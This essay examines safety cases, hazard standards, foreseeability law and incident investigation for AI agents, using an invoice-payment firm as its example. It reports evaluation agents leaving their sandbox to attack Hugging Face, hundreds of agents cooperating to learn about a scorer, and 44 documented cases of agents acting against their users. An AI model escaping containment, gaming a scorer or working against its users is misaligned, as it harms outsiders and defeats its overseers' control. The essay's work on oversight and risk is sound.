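Unresolved doubts can easily outweigh good test results. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to account for them, by treating the system as certain to fail if any of its assumptions is false. Suppose the firm estimates from its tests a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious loss this year, but there is a 1% chance that the tests rest on a false assumption. The overall chance of a serious loss is then about 1.01%. Ten times as much testing would reduce it only to about 1.00%, while halving the chance of a false assumption would nearly halve it.

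A safety case can go badly wrong, as it did for the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230. The aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They did not seriously look for reasons it might be unsafe, left many hazards open or unclassified, and missed the chance to find the design flaws behind the fire.

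A reviewer who is paid to find defeaters, and whom the project manager can't overrule, would reduce this danger. Reviewers can overlook things too, so the list of defeaters may be as incomplete as the list of failures. But it is easier to find a false assumption about the payment gate than to find every possible cause of a bad payment.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a safety case covering only public release would have come too late. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards desired behaviour) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, it put forward a proposal on safety cases for training.

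A safety case is harder to make for training because the model changes while the case is in force. Developers can't base the case on the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. They would have to rely mainly on what the model can access during training, how quickly staff would notice a problem, and whether staff could stop the run.

### Standards that expect unknown hazards

Carmakers have had to deal with unknown hazards for some time. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs when a vehicle works as designed but the design is inadequate. For example, a camera might mistake a shadow for an obstacle and make the car brake on a motorway.

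The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Once testers discover a new hazardous situation, the developer can address it. After release, developers continue the search by monitoring the system.

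This approach makes sense for the invoice firm too. It is hard to show that what remains unknown is small, because the rule of three applies to test driving just as it does to test invoices. Roads also change more slowly than a shared store, so a carmaker can rely on old results for longer.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case. It gives developers long lists of matters to consider, but doesn't prescribe a fixed set of tests or a pass mark. Developers must also check whether the claims in the case still hold while the product is in use, using measurements called safety performance indicators.

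For the invoice firm, one indicator could be how long repeated errors go unnoticed. If staff take five weeks to notice one, the claim that they notice within three weeks is false, even if the error cost only $20. The firm can then correct its safety case before it relies on the same claim to limit a more expensive failure. This works even for types of failure nobody anticipated, because the indicator tests the claim whatever caused the error.

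Neither standard provides a way to calculate the risk from undiscovered hazards. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar gap in IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but says that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

### What the law expects people to foresee

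Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". The word "reasonably" means that the duty doesn't extend to every conceivable risk, but a developer probably can't escape it by failing to look for risks.

The Act also requires developers to consider interactions, because its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes behaviour that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Article 9 requires developers to evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after release, so they may later have to manage a failure that was unforeseeable at first.

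The Act doesn't specify how precisely a developer has to describe a risk to count as having foreseen it. Courts have faced this question in negligence cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable.

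A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, an English court reached the opposite result. A cover had fallen into a vat of very hot liquid, and an unexpected chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a worker. A burn from a splash was foreseeable, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

The two cases show that whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how specifically it is described. In the Hugging Face incident, "agents leave their sandbox and enter someone else's computers" was much easier to foresee than "hundreds of agents cooperate to learn about a scorer". These British cases don't decide how an American court would treat OpenAI, but lawyers on either side would have good reason to argue about which description to use.

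### Who should investigate

Usually only the developer has the facts needed to judge whether a failure was foreseeable and whether a repair will work. METR has called for independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, METR had already published a report in May 2026 documenting 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

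METR wants investigators to find out what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. It also wants them to trace the behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's planned remedy addresses those causes. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, they could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

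In their six days at OpenAI, the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack could describe how the agents behaved, but they couldn't test whether a change in training would have prevented the attack. Such a test could take weeks or months.

Developers have legitimate reasons to resist some of this. Training data is commercially valuable, and transcripts can contain private information or details that would help an attacker. Investigators who need a company's permission may hesitate to criticise it, and METR depends on developers for much of its access.

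Aviation has a partial solution. In many countries, a public body investigates accidents separately from the regulator and the courts, to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. It has legal powers to obtain evidence, so it doesn't depend on the airline's cooperation. By contrast, Article 73 of the AI Act leaves the developer to investigate a serious incident involving its own high-risk system. Until it has informed the authorities, the developer must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Such a rule would have discouraged the kind of repair that wiped the message board at OpenAI.

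Good investigations would also improve the estimates. If developers all recorded incidents the same way and sorted them by type, outsiders could calculate how often new types still appear across the industry. They could not do this reliably with only 44 incidents.

### Whether to build it, and how to begin

Sometimes the system should not be built at all. Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable, proposed judging technologies by how catastrophic their accidents could be and how costly it would be to do without them. He thought people should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict some other technologies, and tolerate and improve others, such as chemical plants and airliners.

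By that standard, the invoice firm can reasonably go ahead. Its agents could cost it money, but the bank can cap the loss, and clerks could do the work instead. A group of agents controlling a country's electricity supply would be very different, because its failures could kill people and nobody could show by testing that they were rare enough.

There are two main objections to Perrow's approach. The first is that giving up a technology means giving up its benefits, and a competitor or another country may build it anyway. The second is that judging whether a system could cause a catastrophe requires foresight, and a company may not realise how much harm its agents could do. For example, OpenAI's evaluation agents were supposed to be working on exercises in isolation. However, working out what agents could reach is usually easier than working out everything they might do with it.

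Littlewood and Strigini suggest that if a new computer would replace something that already works safely, people should be sceptical of any plan that needs it to be extremely reliable. But if the computer would provide a substantial new benefit, people can weigh that benefit against the fairly low level of reliability that anyone can demonstrate.

Between refusing and going ahead fully, a firm can begin with limited use. The invoice firm might proceed in stages:

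| Stage | What the agents may do | Most they can lose through payments | Reason to stay at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments for clerks to check and send | Nothing, if the clerks catch every error | New types of failure still appear often |
| 2 | Pay confirmed suppliers from a small budget | $1,000 a day | Staff take too long to notice errors |
| 3 | Make all routine payments | $10,000 a day and $50,000 a month | A new model has just replaced the old one |

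The main argument for limited use is that some failures appear only in real work, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

Limited use can still harm people who never agreed to take part, as even an evaluation did at Hugging Face. A firm should therefore limit what its agents can do to outsiders before it starts learning from their mistakes. Small trials can also miss failures that arise only with many agents, and clerks may stop reading the drafts carefully after a few weeks without problems.

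Before the trial begins, the firm should write down its conditions for moving to the next stage. Otherwise the manager who has promised savings will be tempted to decide that the results are good enough. The firm should also move back a stage when it changes the model.

Delay also costs money. Suppose the full system would save the firm $50,000 a month, and the worst failure could cost $5 million. Another month of limited use is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that failure by more than one percentage point. Nobody can calculate that reduction for a failure nobody has imagined, so the firm would do better to limit the damage a failure could cause than to debate how likely it is.
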